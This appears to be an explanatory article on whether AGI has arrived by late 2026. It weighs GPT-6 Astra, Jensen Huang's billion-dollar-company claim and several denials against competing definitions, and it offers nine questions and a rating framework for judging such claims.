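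| OpenAI's other definition: "generally smarter than humans" | Undecided | It does not specify which humans or which tasks |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | The games cover only one kind of learning |
| OpenAI's Charter: highly autonomous, and better than humans at most valuable work | No | Astra was unreliable at office work and has no body for physical work |
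| Aguirre: independent, and as good as top experts at essentially everything | No | It fell short of ordinary professionals at many jobs |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No, by Marcus's estimate | It may have met one or two |

The judgement on "Competent AGI" is the closest. Astra surely beats the median skilled adult at many tasks, including most of mathematics. It might already pass if "most" tasks means just over half of a list with plenty of mathematics, coding and reading, but it would almost certainly fail if the list were based on professionals' daily work and the threshold were closer to nine in ten.

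OpenAI's president announced the AGI era with Astra, but the model did not meet the company's best-known definition of AGI, the one in its Charter. That definition is vague too, but even if it covered only work at a computer, a system that could not meet Epoch's standard for an employee would hardly outperform people at most of that work.

It is also hard to find a definition that Astra met and every earlier model failed. Older models also meet the first three definitions in the table. Forrester's definition might exclude them, but the firm's analysts wrote that Claude Fable would also qualify in the right harness. Astra was a large step forward in learning unfamiliar tasks, but it did not cross any widely used line between AI and AGI.

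### Have later models changed the answer?

OpenAI never released its next planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Live Science reported in October that the company had abandoned the rollout because of safety concerns. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

That proof further strengthens the evidence of depth in mathematics, but the definitions Astra failed require much more than mathematics. The new models can also do longer tasks, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. So the Charter's definition and Aguirre's are still unmet as of early December 2026.

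"Competent AGI" is harder to rule out now than it was in September. Ethan Mollick, whose own standard for AGI is similar, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Properly comparing the model with skilled adults on a few hundred ordinary jobs could settle whether he is too generous or too strict, but newer models will probably be out before anyone finishes that work.

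## What should one ask when someone claims that AGI has arrived?

New models come out faster than anyone can compare them properly with skilled adults, so people will probably keep announcing AGI before the evidence is available. Nine questions help to judge such an announcement, starting with what the claim means, because nobody can weigh the evidence without knowing that.

1. Whose definition is it, and did they fix it before the result? Without a definition, the only possible verdict is that the speaker hasn't said enough. A definition chosen after the results is a description of the system rather than a test it passed, because anyone can write a definition to fit a system they have already tried.
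2. Which system is it: one model, a model with tools, or several models together? If the best results come from different models, none of them has shown the breadth of the whole group. A score that needed special tools counts only for the model with those tools.
3. Which tasks did the system do, and who chose them? If the developer picked them after seeing where its system does well, high scores show depth but are weak evidence of breadth. The same scores count for much more if an outsider picked a wide range of tasks in advance.
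4. Which people are in the comparison? A system can beat most adults at a specialist job and still be worse than nearly everyone who does it for a living, so the answer can turn "human level" from true to false.
5. Is the score an average, a best run or a reliable minimum? A best run shows only that success is possible. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that asking for success 80% of the time instead of 50% cuts the length of job that AI can do alone from 12 hours to 70 minutes.
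6. Who set the goal, and how often did a person step in? If someone split the job into steps and corrected mistakes, the result doesn't show that the system could have done it alone. That would defeat a claim based on OpenAI's Charter but not one based on the definition of Chen and colleagues, which doesn't require autonomy.
7. Who checked? If only the developer has seen the full results, an outside test could still change the verdict in either direction. A proof that a computer has checked requires much less trust in the people who announce it.
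8. Who gains from the verdict? A financial interest doesn't make a claim false. It is a reason to rely less on the speaker's own judgement where the evidence is close.
9. What result would count against the claim? If nothing would, the claim isn't really about what the system can do, and good results don't support it either.

A forecaster can answer most of these questions before any results exist. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores forecasts in five areas: playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. For each area, the author had chosen one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks was to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon, or at a similarly hard game, using a generic harness and a model not trained for the purpose. That description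 specifies the task, the people in the comparison and the system. The post is weakest on the question about checking, because the author delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang's claim of March 2026 is a good one to practise on because the whole exchange is public and lasts about three minutes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman offered a definition of AGI that he called perhaps "ridiculous", an AI that could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a successful technology company. Huang asked whether it had to be a good one. Fridman said only that it had to be worth more than a billion dollars, then listed what that would involve, from inventing something and finding customers to managing a team of agents and people. He asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or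 twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

This time the definition came before the answer, which is more than Huang or Greg Brockman offered in September. But Huang immediately loosened it. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion, but "you didn't say forever". Huang imagined an agent making a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, after which the company soon went out of business.

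Two billion customers paying 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars. But Fridman had asked for a company *worth* a billion, and a buyer who expected it to close within months would pay much less. Keeping a company going for a few months is also much easier than Huang's job, which he told Fridman he had been doing for 33 years.

The system was OpenClaw, which the Financial Express describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Neither man said which model it would use. Fridman's list of tasks was fairly broad, but Huang gave a reason for only one item on it. He said that most websites of the early internet companies were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could produce today. That is probably true, but producing a website is a small part of finding customers and managing staff.

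The comparison group also changed during the conversation. Fridman began by comparing AI with Huang himself, while Huang's example compared the agents with the founders of short-lived websites. Huang then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". By the first part of Fridman's definition, Huang's claim therefore fails, since his job is running Nvidia. But it would be unfair to conclude that the agents fall below human level, because hardly any people could build Nvidia either.

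Huang was also describing the best result from many attempts. He said he couldn't have predicted which internet companies would take off, and luck would matter just as much with agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a hit. If 100,000 agents try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99999^100,000). If one did, someone could truthfully announce that an AI had built a billion-dollar company, although anyone who hired one of these agents would almost certainly get nothing. Most human founders fail too, so a fair test would give people and agents the same budget and compare how often each succeeded.

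It isn't clear how independent the agents would be. Fridman's definition allowed people on the team. Huang's evidence that "it's happening right now" was that people in China were getting their agents to look for work and make money, but a person set that goal. Huang didn't say how often the person would have to help.

Huang called an AI-run company "possible" but named no real one, so there was no result to check. The closest real tests are much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) mentions a café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. Huxiu reports that an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving time off too readily. Many new shops lose money, so one loss proves little, but this shop's mistakes were in the kind of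 work that Huang's example left out.

Nvidia gains if people believe that agents can do valuable work. Jacobs (2026) notes in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that three days before the interview came out, Huang said on another podcast that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of AI tokens. Greater token use increases demand for chips. His remark about the zero odds goes against that interest, although it is also rather flattering to Nvidia.

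It is hard to think of a result that would refute Huang's claim. If no such company appears, one may still be possible, and if one appears and collapses, that is what he predicted. He could have made the claim testable by saying, for instance, that one of 1,000 agents, each given $10,000 and no human help, would sell a company for a billion dollars by the end of 2027.

The remaining claim, that an agent could now get very lucky with a simple app, is plausible but falls well short of Fridman's definition, let alone the stricter ones. Other people's estimates from that spring don't help much, because they used different standards. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there", and by AGI he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though unevenly. He and Huang could have given different answers even if they agreed completely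 about what AI could do.

### Denials need the same questions

In February 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that AGI had not arrived. They handle the question about definitions well, because they name older definitions and take three requirements from them: coping with many environments, generalising reliably to new situations and pursuing goals autonomously. However, they set no pass mark for any of these. They also write about "current AI systems" in general, so it isn't clear whether they mean a bare model or an agent with good tools.

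Some of their evidence is out of date. They thought AI struggled with long chains of reasoning. They also wrote that AI's proofs of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. That was a fair point in February, but in September an OpenAI model solved the famous Navier-Stokes problem. Their conclusion may still be right, since AI does much worse at ordinary professional work than at mathematics, but anyone who repeats it in December needs newer evidence.

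Chen and colleagues complain in *Nature* about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", and call this dogmatic. They have a point, but they are open to a similar complaint. They say that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates, but they don't say how much evidence of failure would change their minds.

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the February denial, has given a much better answer elsewhere. In a bet with Miles Brundage, he agreed to accept success on eight of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Both men have to agree on the judges, who can consult anyone and take months to decide. They later softened the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, but they published the change alongside the original wording. Revising a test in public is quite different from raising the standard after a machine has met it.

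Continued disagreement about AGI is a weaker reason to deny that it has arrived. Huxiu suggests that the dispute would be over if AI had really crossed the threshold. But people disagree largely because they define AGI differently, and they could go on doing so however capable AI became.

### Judging the definition itself

The nine questions test a claim against whatever definition the speaker chose. Aguilera Briones proposed a way to judge the definitions in June 2026. He asks whether a definition could settle a public dispute, and rates it low, partial or high on five criteria:

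- Is there a test whose outcome competent people would agree on?
- Does it require breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust to suit the system?
- Does it say whether the system must be autonomous? A definition that clearly says no does as well as one that clearly says yes.
- Does it say precisely what standard or which people the system has to match?
- Does the rule keep its meaning over time, so that people can compare old results with new ones?

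He doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to show. He then applies the definitions to a typical claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He wrote this claim himself, based on arguments people made between 2023 and 2025.

| What the definition measures | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
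|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough and the results hold |
| Paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Position in the "Levels of AGI" matrix | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging AGI" |
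| Ten human abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of poor results on new puzzles |

Aguilera Briones also included the view that no single definition is possible or desirable, which yields no verdict. The claim could be confirmed only under the performance-based definition, which had the lowest ratings. The claim is less demanding than its mention of a well-educated adult makes it sound, because it asks only for "many" tasks and lets the speaker choose them. *A Definition of AGI* uses the same kind of adult but requires a system to match them on all ten abilities. Aguilera Briones argues that the speaker has chosen a definition without saying so, and that this choice decides the verdict. He doesn't conclude that the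 stricter definitions are the true ones.

Fridman's definition would probably get a low rating for stability, since Huang changed what it required within a minute of hearing it.

He also asks who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote its Charter's definition and can gain from either answer, because announcing AGI may attract investors while denying it may keep regulators away. Nobody is responsible for certifying that a system meets that definition. Chollet's tests come from a nonprofit with public rules and numbered versions, though its designers still control the tasks. These questions are the most useful part of the framework, because even a precise definition can leave the decision to someone with a stake in it.

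Asking how AGI was defined matters most to people who have to use definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones cites figures for nineteen Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. They are unlikely to write the tests that everyone else uses. He recommends that such countries at least build enough expertise to dispute an imported definition, check results against it and refuse later changes to it, which he thinks would cost less than buying computing power.

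The ratings deserve less confidence than the questions behind them. One person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody has yet shown that a second scorer would agree. He admits this and publishes his rules so that others can try scoring. He also assembled the performance-based definition from common arguments rather than taking it from a particular author. It scores badly partly because it leaves out details that a careful supporter would include, such as a fixed list of tasks.

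The verdicts are also out of date, because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. For example, the "no" under Chollet's definition relied on a competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles, long before GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games. Repeating the exercise today might change that answer.

Aguilera Briones points out that his ratings would change if a definition had a different purpose. A government that wanted early warning of dangerous AI might reasonably prefer a loose definition to a precise one, since preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.
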